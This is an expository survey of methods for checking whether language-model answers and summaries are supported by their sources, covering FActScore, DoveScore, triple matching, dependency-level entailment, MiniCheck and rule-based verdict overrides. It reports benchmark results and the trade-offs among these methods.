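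Li and colleagues read 321 of GPT-3.5's errors and attributed 66% to missed details or faulty inferences. One involved a claim that a man had been an important Party member but became a traitor. According to the evidence, he seemed to have been a Party leader who "fell out of favor with the regime". The claim and the evidence concern the same man and the same Party, but GPT-3.5 wrongly treated losing favour as betrayal.

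Another 26.8% of the errors arose because the annotators and the model had different information. The annotators had often read the whole web page, while the model received only an extract. Some of these errors may therefore have been reasonable judgements of the text the model had.

### Scientific citations and judges that disagree

Verifiers can also produce very different results for the same scientific report. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran five verifiers on cited answers from four open-weight language models. The models wrote some answers using the methods of OpenScholar and PaperQA2, two systems that summarise research papers. The share of citations judged unsupported ranged from about 3% to about 18%. Part of that range reflects differences between the writing systems, but on the same answers the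 strictest verifier judged three to six times as many citations unsupported as the most lenient one.

Goo and colleagues also tested the verifiers on 208 human-labelled pairs of claim and evidence from SciFact.

| Verifier | False acceptance rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| AttrScore-3B, a small model trained to check citations | 46% | 10% |
| OpenScholar's own citation check | 8% | 50% |
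| GPT-4o | 8% | 54% |
| RAGAS, a toolkit for scoring RAG answers | 4% | 70% |
| DeBERTa, an NLI model | 3% | 75% |

Three of the verifiers also give scores, which separated supported from unsupported claims about equally well, so the differences in the table come largely from the threshold each verifier uses. Goo and colleagues reasonably infer that many of the citations flagged by the strict verifiers were valid. But the SciFact rates can't be used to correct the 3% and 18% figures, because DeBERTa's false alarm rate must be much lower on the AI answers. It flagged 75% of the supported claims in SciFact, but at most about 18% of all the citations in those answers.

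The verifiers also flagged different citations. To measure this, Goo and colleagues used negative-specific agreement:

agreement on flags = 2 × (citations both verifiers flag) ÷ (first verifier's flags + second verifier's flags)

The published rates imply that, of 300 cited sentences, AttrScore flagged 13 and GPT-4o flagged 20, but both flagged only five of the same ones. Doubling those five shared flags and dividing by the 33 total flags gives an agreement score of 0.30. The other two pairs of verifiers scored 0.27 and 0.30. Agreement on accepted citations was 0.90 to 0.96 by the same measure, but high agreement was easy to reach because most citations passed. The exact scores for flagged citations are uncertain because there were so few flags, but a developer who switched verifiers would clearly send a different set of citations for review.

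Judges sometimes agree more closely than this. In OpenBioRQ, the first judge put the share of wrong papers at 15.9% and a second judge put it at 10.6%. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a test of Chinese legal research reports, found high agreement between a language-model judge and a legal expert (kappa of 0.82). That figure combines labels for whether a source exists, whether the report represents it faithfully and whether it applies, so agreement on support alone could be higher or lower.

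Goo and colleagues tried to control the false acceptance rate with conformal prediction, the method Sinha used to set a threshold for hallucinations. They set AttrScore's threshold on statements paired with the wrong passage from the same paper, so that it would flag 90% of them. The same threshold flagged only 37% of SciFact claims that the evidence contradicted. AttrScore gave these claims an average support score of 0.50, compared with 0.20 for the statements paired with wrong passages. Word overlap would not have distinguished supporting from refuting passages in SciFact either, since both had almost the same overlap with their claims (0.064 and 0.055).

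The wrong passages resemble Verma's wrong pages, yet this small model rejected them fairly easily. A bad citation can therefore be easy to catch even when it comes from the same document. A threshold that caught 90% of the contradicted SciFact claims would also have flagged about 46% of the citations in the AI systems' answers.

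## What is lost when text is split into single facts

A chatbot's answer usually contains many claims, and one verdict on the whole answer can't show which are right and which are wrong. Many verifiers therefore split the text into short statements and check each one separately, an approach called decompose-then-verify. This makes individual errors easier to find, but a false claim about how two facts are related may not appear in any of the statements.

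### How FActScore works

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, introduced the best-known version, which has three steps:

1. A language model splits the text into atomic facts, short statements that each carry one piece of information.
2. For each fact, the system retrieves passages from a trusted source, such as Wikipedia, and a second model judges whether the source supports the fact.
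3. The system reports the share of facts that passed.

FActScore = (supported atomic facts) ÷ (all atomic facts)

The claim "Orrin Power sued Tellwood Solar in Leeds in June 2022" splits into three facts: Orrin Power sued Tellwood Solar, the lawsuit was in Leeds, and the lawsuit was in June 2022. The source supports the first two, so the score is 2/3. Entity overlap for the whole claim is 1, but checking each fact separately shows that the date is wrong.

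Min and colleagues tested the method on biographies. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts, so a single label per sentence would have hidden which facts were supported. The method gives every fact equal weight and ignores how the facts are connected. Min and colleagues warn that it may not suit human-written text that deceives by implication.

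### When the link disappears

In the sentence "Tellwood Solar closed its factory in Hull because Orrin Power sued it", the causal link is false. If the sentence is split into two facts, the closure and the lawsuit, both are supported and its FActScore is 100%. Even a perfect judge in step 2 would miss the error, since the split in step 1 removed the causal link. A more careful split would add a third fact, that the lawsuit caused the closure, and the score would fall to 67%.

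In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2024) examined cases where splitting had turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, and the errors they found included missing causal, comparative and contrastive relationships. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) give the example of a sentence claiming that Tokyo has a population of about 14 million because Mount Fuji is the highest mountain in Japan. The causal link is absurd, but the sentence would pass if its two facts were checked separately, because both are true. Chiang and Lee didn't measure how often this happens, but they measured a related problem, in which a fact loses its connection to the person it describes.

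### True facts about two people

Llama-13b-chat wrote a biography of Dick Hanley that said he was born in 1936 and died in 1970. Wikipedia has pages on two men with that name. The swimmer was born in 1936, and the American football figure died in 1970. Each fact matches one of the pages, so the biography's FActScore is 100%, even though it combines two different men into one.

Chiang and Lee collected 500 names that each belong to several people on Wikipedia, and had language models write biographies from retrieved passages. Their modified scoring method, D-FActScore, groups the facts that a reader would take to be about the same person, then matches each group to one Wikipedia page and checks the whole group against that page only. The table shows the results of human scoring of 100 texts per model.

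| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People the text seems to describe | People whose facts it contains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Tulu-v2-13b | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |

Llama's texts nearly always read as a biography of one person, though they contained facts about 1.7 people on average. FActScore ranked Llama above Tulu, but D-FActScore reversed the order. ChatGPT did better because it usually wrote a separate biography for each person.

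The gaps don't show how common the error is in ordinary use, because these models are old and Chiang and Lee chose the names because they were ambiguous. An automated version of D-FActScore also found only part of the problem. For Llama, it measured a gap of 8.9 points between the two scores, while the human annotators found a gap of 16.4.

### MontageLie: true statements in a false order

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) tested the loss of order directly in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*. In one of their examples, Mike is violent towards Amy, she leaves him, and she later goes out with John. If the story is retold with the outing first, the outing seems to have provoked the violence, even though every event is real.

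Their benchmark, MontageLie, has 1,303 source texts, which are television transcripts and passages from books, each with a correct summary. GPT-4o-mini made the false summaries in three steps:

1. It split the correct summary into a list of events in chronological order.
2. A program shuffled the list, reversing a set share of the pairs of events. The share ranged from 80–90% at the easiest level to 5–15% at the hardest.
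3. GPT-4o-mini wrote a new summary one event at a time, presenting each as the next thing to happen.

Ten events in a summary form 45 pairs, so the hardest level reverses only three to six of them. A false story with fewer reversals is closer to the true one.

Zheng and colleagues tested 17 evaluators, programs that score how well a summary matches its source. They measured AUC-ROC, the probability that an evaluator scores a correct summary above a false one. Guessing gives 50%. The table includes DoveScore, the method Zheng and colleagues proposed as a repair, and the best of the 17 evaluators.

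| Evaluator | Easy | Medium | Hard | Hardest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, reading the whole summary | 68.77% | 66.39% | 63.17% | 58.57% | 64.23% |
| Qwen3-32B, reading the whole summary | 65.80% | 65.80% | 63.13% | 59.24% | 63.49% |
| AlignScore, one sentence at a time | 56.51% | 56.89% | 56.82% | 56.30% | 56.63% |
| FActScore, using GPT-4o-mini | 50.85% | 51.06% | 50.24% | 49.65% | 50.45% |
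| DoveScore, using GPT-4o-mini | 69.06% | 68.27% | 65.80% | 57.87% | 65.25% |

All 17 existing evaluators averaged below 65%. FActScore performed at chance, as expected from its design, because shuffling events leaves the individual facts unchanged. The same language model scored almost 14 points higher when it read the whole summary.

Zheng and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini retell the summaries in other ways, for example with flashbacks, while keeping the meaning. Scores barely changed, which they count as a strength, but an evaluator that ignores order would also pass this test.

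A language model wrote all the benchmark's false summaries, so they may not resemble human deception, and they are all in English. They test only the order of events, not stated causes or conditions. The evaluators also had to compare each summary with a source averaging about 4,200 words. The leading models of 2026 are much stronger than those tested and may score higher.

### DoveScore: checking the order as well

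DoveScore sorts the facts into events, which happen at some point in time, and descriptions, which don't depend on order. It checks each fact against the source, as FActScore does. It then lists the correct events twice, once in the order the source gives and once in the order the summary gives, and compares the lists:

order score = 1 − (pairs of events in reversed order ÷ all pairs of events)

DoveScore = α × (share of events supported) × (order score) + (1 − α) × (share of descriptions supported)

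Here α is the share of facts that are events. Suppose a summary reads "Tellwood Solar closed its factory in Hull, and then Orrin Power sued it". Both events are correct, so the FActScore is 100%. But the only pair of events is in the wrong order, so the order score and the DoveScore are both 0.

DoveScore's order check raised the average on MontageLie from FActScore's 50.45% to 65.25%. Most of that gain recovers what splitting had lost, since GPT-4o-mini reached 64.23% by reading the whole summary. At the hardest level, DoveScore did slightly worse than GPT-4o-mini. It would also accept "Tellwood Solar closed its factory in Hull because Orrin Power sued it", since the lawsuit did come first.

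### Does splitting improve verdicts?

Splitting should help when a claim is mostly true. *CREDENCE* (2026) argues that when an NLI model judges a three-part claim as a whole, strong support for two parts can outweigh the evidence against the third. Whether splitting fixes this depends on how the system combines the results. If one refuted part is enough to refute the claim, the system catches the error, but under a majority vote the two true parts would still outvote the false one. *CREDENCE* describes both rules in different places. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports the same weakness in its own system, which tended to accept compound claims on partial evidence when it had not split them.

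Tests of how splitting affects the final verdict give mixed results. Hu, Long and Wang compared several verifiers with and without splitting. The table shows the verifiers' balanced accuracy on WiCE, a set of single claims from Wikipedia, and FELM, a set of longer ChatGPT answers. VeriScore's method splits text into fewer, larger pieces than FActScore's.

| Texts | Verifier | Not split | VeriScore's split | FActScore's split |
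|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE | AlignScore | 54.8% | 52.2% | 56.9% |
| WiCE | MiniCheck | 80.0% | 74.7% | 71.1% |
| FELM | MiniCheck | 56.8% | 59.0% | 56.3% |
| FELM | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3% | 67.3% | 57.9% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that splitting tends to help weak verifiers and harm strong ones. Short statements are easier to judge, but every split and every extra search can introduce an error, and a strong verifier gains too little from the shorter text to offset those errors. If a claim passes only when all its parts do, a verifier that wrongly flags 5% of true facts would flag a true claim with four parts 18.5% of the time, assuming the errors are independent.

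Some of the harm comes from poor splits, which a model can partly repair. When Hu and colleagues had GPT-4o review the FActScore-style splits for errors and redo them, GPT-4o-mini's balanced accuracy on FELM rose from 57.9% to 67.0%, slightly above its result without splitting.

Splitting seems to lower scores most on claims that link several facts. *Reasoning-CV* (Zheng and Lee, 2025) tested MiniCheck, a small model trained to check claims against documents, on HoVer claims that need two, three or four linked facts. Splitting lowered its score by 4.2, 10.0 and 13.9 points, respectively. Across five test sets, its average score fell from 73.3 to 65.7. The larger drops on HoVer claims with more facts could occur because splitting breaks the links between facts, or because these claims have more parts, each with its own chance of error.

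*MiniCheck* (2024) found that splitting claims into single facts made almost no difference for GPT-4 and had mixed results for specialised checkers, at two to four times the cost. Even for numerical claims, the evidence conflicts. *QuanTemp* (2024) reports a large improvement from splitting, but *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that it lowered performance, mainly because some sub-questions led the model away from the point at issue.

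*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2026) attributes the conflicting results on splitting claims to differences in evidence. The researchers split 399 rumours from Twitter and had people choose evidence for each part and label the part true, false or unverified. A language model's F1 score was 0.564 without splitting and 0.627 with both the matched evidence and the labels. With the matched evidence alone it was 0.549, so the gain also depended on the labels. Most real systems have neither the matched evidence nor the correct labels. On another dataset, where each part came with all the evidence for the claim and no labels, splitting lowered F1 from 0.755 to 0.688.

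### What a split has to preserve

A split can replace the original claim safely if it meets two conditions:

- The claim entails every part. Otherwise a true claim can fail because of something it never said. Splitting "If Tellwood Solar loses the case, it will close" into "Tellwood Solar will close" breaks this condition.
- The parts together entail the claim. Otherwise a false claim can pass, as happens when "because" disappears.

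Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026) reviewed 121 works for *SoK*, a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, and found no criterion for when splitting a claim preserves its truth. Researchers often test only whether a split is correct. *DecMetrics* (2025) comes closer to such a criterion because it also scores completeness.

The most developed attempt to keep the links is a method by Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026), in *TriQua*. It stores each fact in the same four slots as the running example, with qualifiers that can also record a cause or a sequence. The false claim about the factory becomes:

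(Tellwood Solar, closed, its factory in Hull) – (cause, Orrin Power sued it)

The judge can now accept the claim about the closure and mark its stated cause as unsupported. Two language models checked TriQua's output and classified 98% to 99.6% of the extracted facts as entailed by the original text. This check doesn't measure how much of the original meaning was kept, so a system that dropped every "because" could score just as well.

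On a collection of short claims with evidence supplied, TriQua beat two other splitting methods overall but scored lower than a model that read each claim whole. With the larger of two Qwen3.5 models, F1 was 85.9 for TriQua and 86.2 without splitting. With the smaller model, the scores were 83.5 and 87.6. Liu and colleagues attribute most of the gap to false alarms, since rejecting one part can cause the whole claim to be rejected, although some of the original labels were also wrong or ambiguous. These overall scores don't measure how well TriQua catches false causes in particular.

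*TRUST Agents* (2026) splits a claim into parts and returns them with a logical formula that connects them and, where relevant, a list of causal links. The formula helps with "either" and "if", but a plain "and" can still lose information. In the paper's example, a claim that a policy reduced unemployment and increased wages in 2024 may become one part about unemployment, one about wages and one about the period. If the system checks the period separately, it may confirm that wages rose without confirming that they rose in 2024.

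Another option is to split only some sentences. *ElementCheck* (2026) prompts a language model to rate how much a sentence would benefit from splitting, with dense temporal and causal connections listed as a reason to split. Sentences with many such connections are hard to judge whole, but splitting them can also lose the most connections.

Even a split that met both conditions could miss the deception in MontageLie, because the text may never state the false cause, leaving readers to infer it from the order of events. Kekatos and colleagues point out more generally that a split can preserve what a text states without preserving what it implies, so a verifier that checks only stated facts and links would still need a way to judge what they imply together.

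## Checks that compare the relation itself

The most direct fix is to write out who does what to whom in both the claim and the source, then compare the two. Researchers have tried this with extracted facts, grammatical links and graphs, and have also trained verifiers on errors that word matching can't find. Several of these methods still rely on names or an ordinary NLI model to decide the verdict.

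### Triple matching

GraphEval+, a system described in *Graphing the Truth* (2025), uses triples of subject, relation and object, like those in QuCo-RAG, to check a language model's answer in three steps:

1. It extracts triples from both the source and the answer.
2. For each triple in the answer, it finds the source triples closest in meaning.
3. An NLI model judges the answer's triple against those source triples only.

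The claim "Tellwood Solar sued Orrin Power" becomes the triple (Tellwood Solar, sued, Orrin Power), and the closest source triple is (Orrin Power, sued, Tellwood Solar). A program that compared the two slot by slot would reject the claim. GraphEval+ instead uses an NLI model to decide, and that model could accept the swap, as BERT did on HANS. NLI models also have trouble with long premises, and the short premises in GraphEval+ do help with that.

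Comparing slots exactly would avoid the NLI model, but it would reject paraphrases. A program that compares only the words would treat the relation in "Orrin Power took Tellwood Solar to court" as different from "sued". A developer could map every relation to a fixed list, but the list might lack the one the text uses. *LLM-based Triplet Extraction from Financial Reports* (2026) gives the example of a company whose net cash was "largely driven by investing activities". "Driven by" isn't on the list in that example, so the study's metric counts the relation as a hallucination even though the words are in the text.

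Passives cause a similar problem. *Enoki* (2026) instructs the model to record passive relations as passives, so "Tellwood Solar was sued by Orrin Power" gives (Tellwood Solar, was sued by, Orrin Power). This triple states the same fact as the source triple, but with the names in opposite slots. A matcher that ignored name order would accept it, but would also accept every role swap.

Implied relations are even harder to check. *Enoki* limits extraction to explicit information. The source sentence implies that Tellwood Solar had a factory in Hull, because the company closed it, but the only explicit relation is "closed". A strict matcher would therefore flag the true claim that Tellwood Solar had a factory there.

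Triples can also cause false acceptances. From "Conspiracy theorists say that Barack Obama was born in Kenya", *Enoki*'s rules extract the birthplace as one triple and the attribution as another. Splitting them makes sense for an answer whose parts need separate checks. If a verifier split a source the same way, though, the source would seem to support the claim that Obama was born in Kenya.

A plain triple has no slot for a date either, so (Orrin Power, sued, Tellwood Solar) would match a claim that dates the lawsuit to June 2022. *MedRAGChecker* (2026), a verifier for medical answers, includes negation, uncertainty and conditions in the relation, as in (Drug A, may cause, Side effect X). This distinguishes "may cause" from "causes", but longer relations are less likely to match word for word.

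The extractor can also miss a triple. If the missing triple comes from the source, the verifier may flag a true claim. If it comes from the claim, that part of the claim goes unchecked. *SAFE* (2026) therefore includes a second pass, in which a model compares the text with the extracted list and adds any facts the first pass missed.

Even with these refinements, triples may be no better than short sentences. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared several detectors on three datasets using AUC-ROC, the same ranking score that Zheng and colleagues used for MontageLie. RefChecker, which turns an answer into a graph of relations and compares it with references, averaged 75.6% on answers from LLaMA2-13B. RAGAS, which splits the answer into short statements, averaged 76.9%. RefChecker also scored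 slightly lower than RAGAS on answers from the other two language models.

### Relation extractors rely on names too

Triple matching relies on the extractor to get the relation from the text. Wang, Hooi and colleagues (2023) tested this in *EntRED* with LUKE, a strong relation extractor, on the standard dataset TACRED. The task is to choose the relation between two marked entities in each sentence. Given only the two names, LUKE still chose the correct relation in more than 70% of the test sentences.

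They then replaced people and organisations with others of the same type from Wikipedia. If the new names also revealed the relation, the program drew another pair. LUKE's F1 score fell from 72.7% to 45.0%, a relative drop of 38% (the paper gives 44%, which doesn't match its scores). The table compares LUKE with three modified versions.

| Version | F1 on TACRED | F1 with replaced names |
|---|---|---|
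| LUKE | 72.7% | 45.0% |
| Entity types instead of names | 44.9% | 45.9% |
| Entity types added to names | 72.3% | 61.2% |
| CoRE, which corrects for what the names alone suggest | 74.6% | 61.7% |

When the names were replaced, LUKE did no better than a version that received only types such as "person" or "organisation". Adding the types to the names recovered more than half of the loss, almost as much as the more elaborate CoRE did. The loss is probably larger than random replacements would cause, because Wang and colleagues rejected any names that made the task easy. LUKE also dates from 2020, so the result may not apply to the large language models that now extract triples.

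But those models can also answer from memory, as McKenna and colleagues showed. If an extractor recorded that Google owns YouTube when the source mentions only advertising, the comparison step could not detect the error.

### Testing each grammatical link

Goyal and Durrett (2020), in *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment*, used the claim's grammar instead of extracted triples. A parser connects each word to the word it depends on, such as a subject to its verb. Their model separately judges whether the source supports each of these connections, called dependency arcs.

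"Tellwood Solar sued Orrin Power" has one arc linking "sued" to its subject and another linking "sued" to its object. In the source, Orrin Power sued Tellwood Solar, so neither arc is supported. Judging each arc separately shows which part of the claim is wrong, which a single verdict on the sentence can't do.

In 2020, Goyal and Durrett found that their model detected errors in paraphrases and summaries better than sentence-level and question-generation methods. *Evaluation of Text Generation*, a survey from the same year, also reports that the model agreed more closely with human judgements.

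Newer verifiers have outperformed the dependency-arc model. In the 2024 *MiniCheck* tests, a later version of the model averaged 64.9% balanced accuracy, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4. On CNN/Daily Mail summaries it scored 50.8%, barely better than guessing. It still beat an NLI model with 100 times as many parameters, which averaged 61.0%. Each arc connects words within one sentence, so the method can't represent the order of events across sentences, which DoveScore was designed to compare.

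### Scoring the links in an answer

Kaman (2026), in *Hallucination detection in retrieval-augmented language models by Z-number evidence fusion*, returned to grammatical links with a method called Z-FMN. It turns an answer into a network whose nodes are content words, and links two words if they are at most three dependency arcs apart. It then scores every word and link using three kinds of evidence:

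- how confidently the language model wrote the words, and how often they recur in ten new answers to the same prompt
- whether an NLI model finds that the source supports the sentence
- whether the new answers contradict the sentence

Each kind of evidence produces an amount of support, r, and an amount of opposition, s:

belief = r ÷ (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s ÷ (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 ÷ (r + s + 2)

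risk = 1 − (belief + uncertainty ÷ 2)

For the NLI evidence, r and s are ten times the probabilities of entailment and contradiction. If those probabilities are 0.7 and 0.1, belief is 0.7, uncertainty is 0.2 and the risk is 0.2. If both are only 0.05 because most of the probability is on "neutral", uncertainty rises to 0.67 and the risk is 0.5. When Z-FMN combines the three results, it gives more weight to those with less uncertainty, so a neutral NLI verdict has little influence.

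Kaman tested the method on 1,350 RAGTruth answers from three open-weight models. The answers had 201,782 links, of which 7.4% counted as hallucinated. The last two columns show how many of the hallucinated links a reviewer would find by checking only the riskiest 10% or 20% of links.

| Method | AUC-ROC on links | Found in riskiest 10% | Found in riskiest 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z-FMN | 79.3% | 40.7% | 59.7% |
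| NLI against the source | 76.7% | 37.4% | 56.5% |
| SelfCheckGPT, which compares the new answers | 72.5% | 30.8% | 49.6% |
| The model's word probabilities | 61.0% | 13.0% | 27.5% |

Most of the improvement over plain NLI came from data-to-text answers, where the source is structured data instead of prose. On question answering, plain NLI did better by 1.5 to 3.0 points. A simple average of the three risks reached 78.7%, so the more complicated formula added little to the ranking. The formula does help show what is wrong with a link, because contradicted links tend to have less uncertainty than invented ones.

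These results don't show that Z-FMN can detect swapped roles. Its links have no direction, so "Tellwood Solar sued Orrin Power" and its reverse produce the same network. Two of the three kinds of evidence apply to the whole sentence, so the NLI model would have to detect the swap or the new answers would have to contradict it. The labels are also imprecise, because a link counts as hallucinated if either of its words is in a passage that annotators marked, even if the link is correct.

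Z-FMN is also slow. Generating and scoring the ten extra answers took one to about two minutes per answer on free cloud hardware. That may be acceptable for reviewing stored answers, but not for checking a chatbot's reply before the user sees it.

### Matching each name to its evidence

Jia and colleagues developed evidence-aligned entity verification, or EAEV, partly to stop keyword matches from passing as support. For every name, number or noun phrase in an answer, it selects the most relevant stretch of the retrieved text and calculates a support score. For a name, the formula is:

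support = 0.45 × name match + 0.45 × cosine similarity + 0.10 × (number match + bonus)

EAEV adds a bonus to the score if the evidence contains key terms from the question and subtracts a penalty if simple text patterns reveal a contradiction. It then recalculates the score after removing the strongest piece of evidence or stripping out punctuation, capitals and spacing, on the theory that these changes affect the score more when the match is accidental than when the support is real.

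The scores mostly measure whether the entity is present. In "Tellwood Solar sued Orrin Power", both names match the source exactly. Given the same evidence, swapping the companies changes neither their cosine similarity nor the number match. The names also still match after punctuation and capitals are removed. Only the contradiction patterns could catch the swap at this stage.

Jia and colleagues used these scores to label training data, then fine-tuned a language model to make the final judgment by repeating each answer with tags around the unsupported entities. The table shows the average AUC-ROC on RAGTruth, HotpotQA and DelucionQA, a set of questions about car manuals. TSV, which examines the language model's internal activations, was the strongest of the 11 competing methods.

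| Language model | TSV | EAEV |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.4% | 84.7% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 77.0% | 79.6% |
| LLaMA2-13B | 84.2% | 87.6% |

Removing the test with altered evidence lowered the largest model's average score by 5.5 points, more than removing any other part. These scores are for whole answers. When Jia and colleagues scored individual entities on RAGTruth, the same model reached only 78.3%.

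One published example involves a wrong relation. The retrieved text gives the heights of Masherbrum and Khunyang Chhish as 7,821 and 7,823 metres, but the answer states that Masherbrum is taller. The fine-tuned model correctly detected a hallucination, although it tagged "Masherbrum" and "7821 m", which both match the source. The mistake is the word "taller", which isn't an entity. The model may therefore have learned something about relations that its training scores don't measure, but one example can't show how often it would catch such errors.

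### Training on claims that need several facts

The developers of *MiniCheck* tried to change what a verifier learns. They generated training examples in which matching one sentence isn't enough. Their first method starts from a claim written by a person:

1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into atomic facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only when combined.
3. GPT-4 writes a document containing all these sentences, which supports the claim.
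4. GPT-4 writes further documents, each with one sentence left out. The program keeps a document as an unsupported example if a check by GPT-4 finds that the fact no longer follows.
5. The program merges different sets of facts into smaller claims, and pairs these with the documents too.

Suppose the claim is that Orrin Power sued Tellwood Solar in Leeds. GPT-4 might write one sentence stating that Orrin Power filed the lawsuit in its home city and another stating that its home city is Leeds. If the first sentence is left out, the document can still name both companies and Leeds without placing the lawsuit there. Entity overlap stays at 1, but the document no longer supports the claim. If the second sentence is left out, Leeds may disappear from the document, in which case a name lookup would catch the problem. The training data therefore contains some wrong-relation claims, but it doesn't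 separate them from claims with missing names.

The second method starts from human-written documents. GPT-4 summarises each third of a document in one sentence, and the program pairs that summary with the other two thirds or with a copy of the same third that has one sentence removed. GPT-4 then labels which facts in the summary the paired text still supports. The other thirds are useful because they usually share the summary's topic without necessarily supporting it.

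The two methods produced only 14,000 examples. Training AlignScore, an existing verifier, on them raised its average balanced accuracy from 70.4% to 72.7%. The researchers' best model, also trained on 21,000 difficult NLI pairs, scored 74.7%. GPT-4 scored 75.3%, but running it on the 13,000 test claims cost $107, compared with 24 cents for the small model.

These scores come from LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that the same researchers assembled from ten datasets. People labelled all the claims, most of which came from recent language models, and nobody planted errors in them. The benchmark later gained an eleventh dataset, RAGTruth. *HalluGuard* (Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues, 2025) contains a newer comparison that includes a larger version of MiniCheck. The table shows six of the 18 models compared there.

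| Model | Average balanced accuracy | RAGTruth | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 77.6% | 85.9% | 60.2% |
| MiniCheck-7B | 77.4% | 84.0% | 59.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.2% | 86.1% | 60.9% |
| GPT-4o | 75.9% | 84.3% | 59.6% |
| HalluGuard-4B | 75.7% | 84.0% | 60.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 73.8% | 83.7% | 57.5% |

HalluGuard-4B is Qwen3-4B further trained on synthetic claims and on explanations from a larger model. It gained a modest 1.9 points from this training but lost 3.8 points on CNN/Daily Mail summaries. Specialised training can make a small verifier competitive with much larger general models, at least those of 2024 and 2025.

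Even for the model with the best average, the two error rates add up to about 45 percentage points. Some of this error may come from the labels, as in AttributionBench. Both benchmarks include ExpertQA, on which no model here exceeded 61%. LLM-AggreFact doesn't report wrong-relation claims separately, so a model could rank higher without getting better at detecting them.

*MiniCheck* also accepts a claim only if a single document supports all of it. A claim that needs facts from two documents would fail unless the developer joined the documents first.

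### Meaning graphs as input

*When Does Meaning Backfire?* tested Abstract Meaning Representation, a graph format that labels the participants in an event by their roles. In "The judge advised the scientist", the judge is labeled ARG0, the one who acts, and the scientist is labeled ARG1. Swapping the two people swaps their labels, so the graph contains the information needed to tell the two sentences apart.

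The researchers fine-tuned BERT on MNLI in several ways, then tested it on HANS, where half of the pairs are entailments.

| Input to BERT | HANS pairs labelled entailment | Accuracy on HANS | Accuracy on MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 94.7% | 52% | 84% |
| Graph only | 98.3% | 51% | 74% |
| Text and graph, both as text | about 13% | 47% | 83% |

With only the graphs, BERT accepted even more pairs than with only the text. The graphs for "The judge and the president advised the scientist" and "The scientist advised the judge" share most of their labels, and BERT may have learned to match labels instead of checking each person's role. With text and graphs combined, BERT rejected most pairs, including many true ones. Neither version could tell true pairs from false ones.

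Adding the graphs to the text raised GPT-4o's accuracy on HANS from 82% to 87% but lowered it on MNLI from 91% to 75%. With the graphs, it rejected more pairs on both tests. Most of the extra rejections were right on HANS, where small differences in structure matter, but most were wrong on MNLI, where people often express the same meaning in different words. For example, the graphs for "look for" and "find" differ even when the sentences mean much the same.

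### What strict rules cost

A verifier can also become too strict when its developer adds rules after the judging step. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) followed the evidence for 293 claims from storage to the final verdict. The claims came from FEVER, FEVER 2.0 and AVeriTeC, and the judge was a small Qwen 3.5 model. In the main test, the system searched small collections that contained only evidence chosen by annotators, so the evidence was easy to find.

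After the judge gave its verdict, a program applied four rules. If any of them failed, it changed the verdict to "not enough information".

- Stance: at least one passage must agree with the verdict, according to the judge's own assessment.
- Coverage: for a "supported" verdict, the judge must report that the evidence covers the claim.
- Conflict: the judge must choose "conflicting evidence" when its passages point in opposite directions, and only then.
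- Attribution: if the claim contains a word such as "said" or "announced", a second model call checks who said what and when.

The system labelled 34 claims "not enough information" when annotators had marked them as supported or refuted. In 33 of these cases, the judge had received the complete evidence, so a better search wouldn't have helped. The judge did not reach a verdict in 15 of those 33, and the rules overturned its verdict in the other 18.

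The next table covers all 24 verdicts that the rules changed, including some on claims with other labels. The coverage rule changed none.

| Rule | Verdicts changed | Right before, wrong after | Wrong before, right after | Wrong both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stance | 9 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Attribution | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Conflict | 5 | 0 | 3 | 2 |

On AVeriTeC's real-world claims, the rules lowered accuracy from 71% to 65%, just below the 66% that always answering "refuted" would have scored. The 71% and 65% scores come from the same replies, so random variation between runs can't explain the drop.

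The attribution rule is the closest of the four to a relation check, and it did the most harm. It was wrongly triggered by a claim that 35% of revenue "goes to states", because the program mistook "states" for a reporting verb. A more careful trigger would avoid that mistake, but the rule also blocked refutations of real attributions because it required an explicit denial.

The stance rule had a different weakness. In two cases, two passages supported a claim only when combined. The judge correctly accepted the claim and marked each passage as partial support, but the rule overturned the verdict because it required one passage with full support. *MiniCheck*'s training examples were built around the same kind of evidence, except that here the facts are in separate passages.

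Most of the 34 errors were on refuted claims, including 19 of the 23 on AVeriTeC. A verifier with only two labels would still have stopped these claims, so these errors aren't false alarms. At least six of the 34 were on supported claims, which a user would have seen wrongly flagged.

Some of the judge's refusals are also defensible. For example, it didn't accept evidence that a film was science fiction as proof that the film wasn't horror. FEVER's instructions about Shakira's citizenship follow much the same logic.

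In five other cases, the judge's reasoning and its assessment of the passages both led to "refuted", but its verdict was "supported". The stance rule detected the mismatch and changed the verdict to "not enough information". Using the judge's passage assessments to choose the label would have corrected all five.

Pavlíček and colleagues also tested the rules, without the attribution check, on ten judges given identical evidence. Across all ten, the rules turned 57 correct verdicts into wrong ones and 22 wrong verdicts into correct ones. The effect varied by judge, from a gain of four correct verdicts to a loss of 15, so a developer who changes the judge needs to retest the rules.

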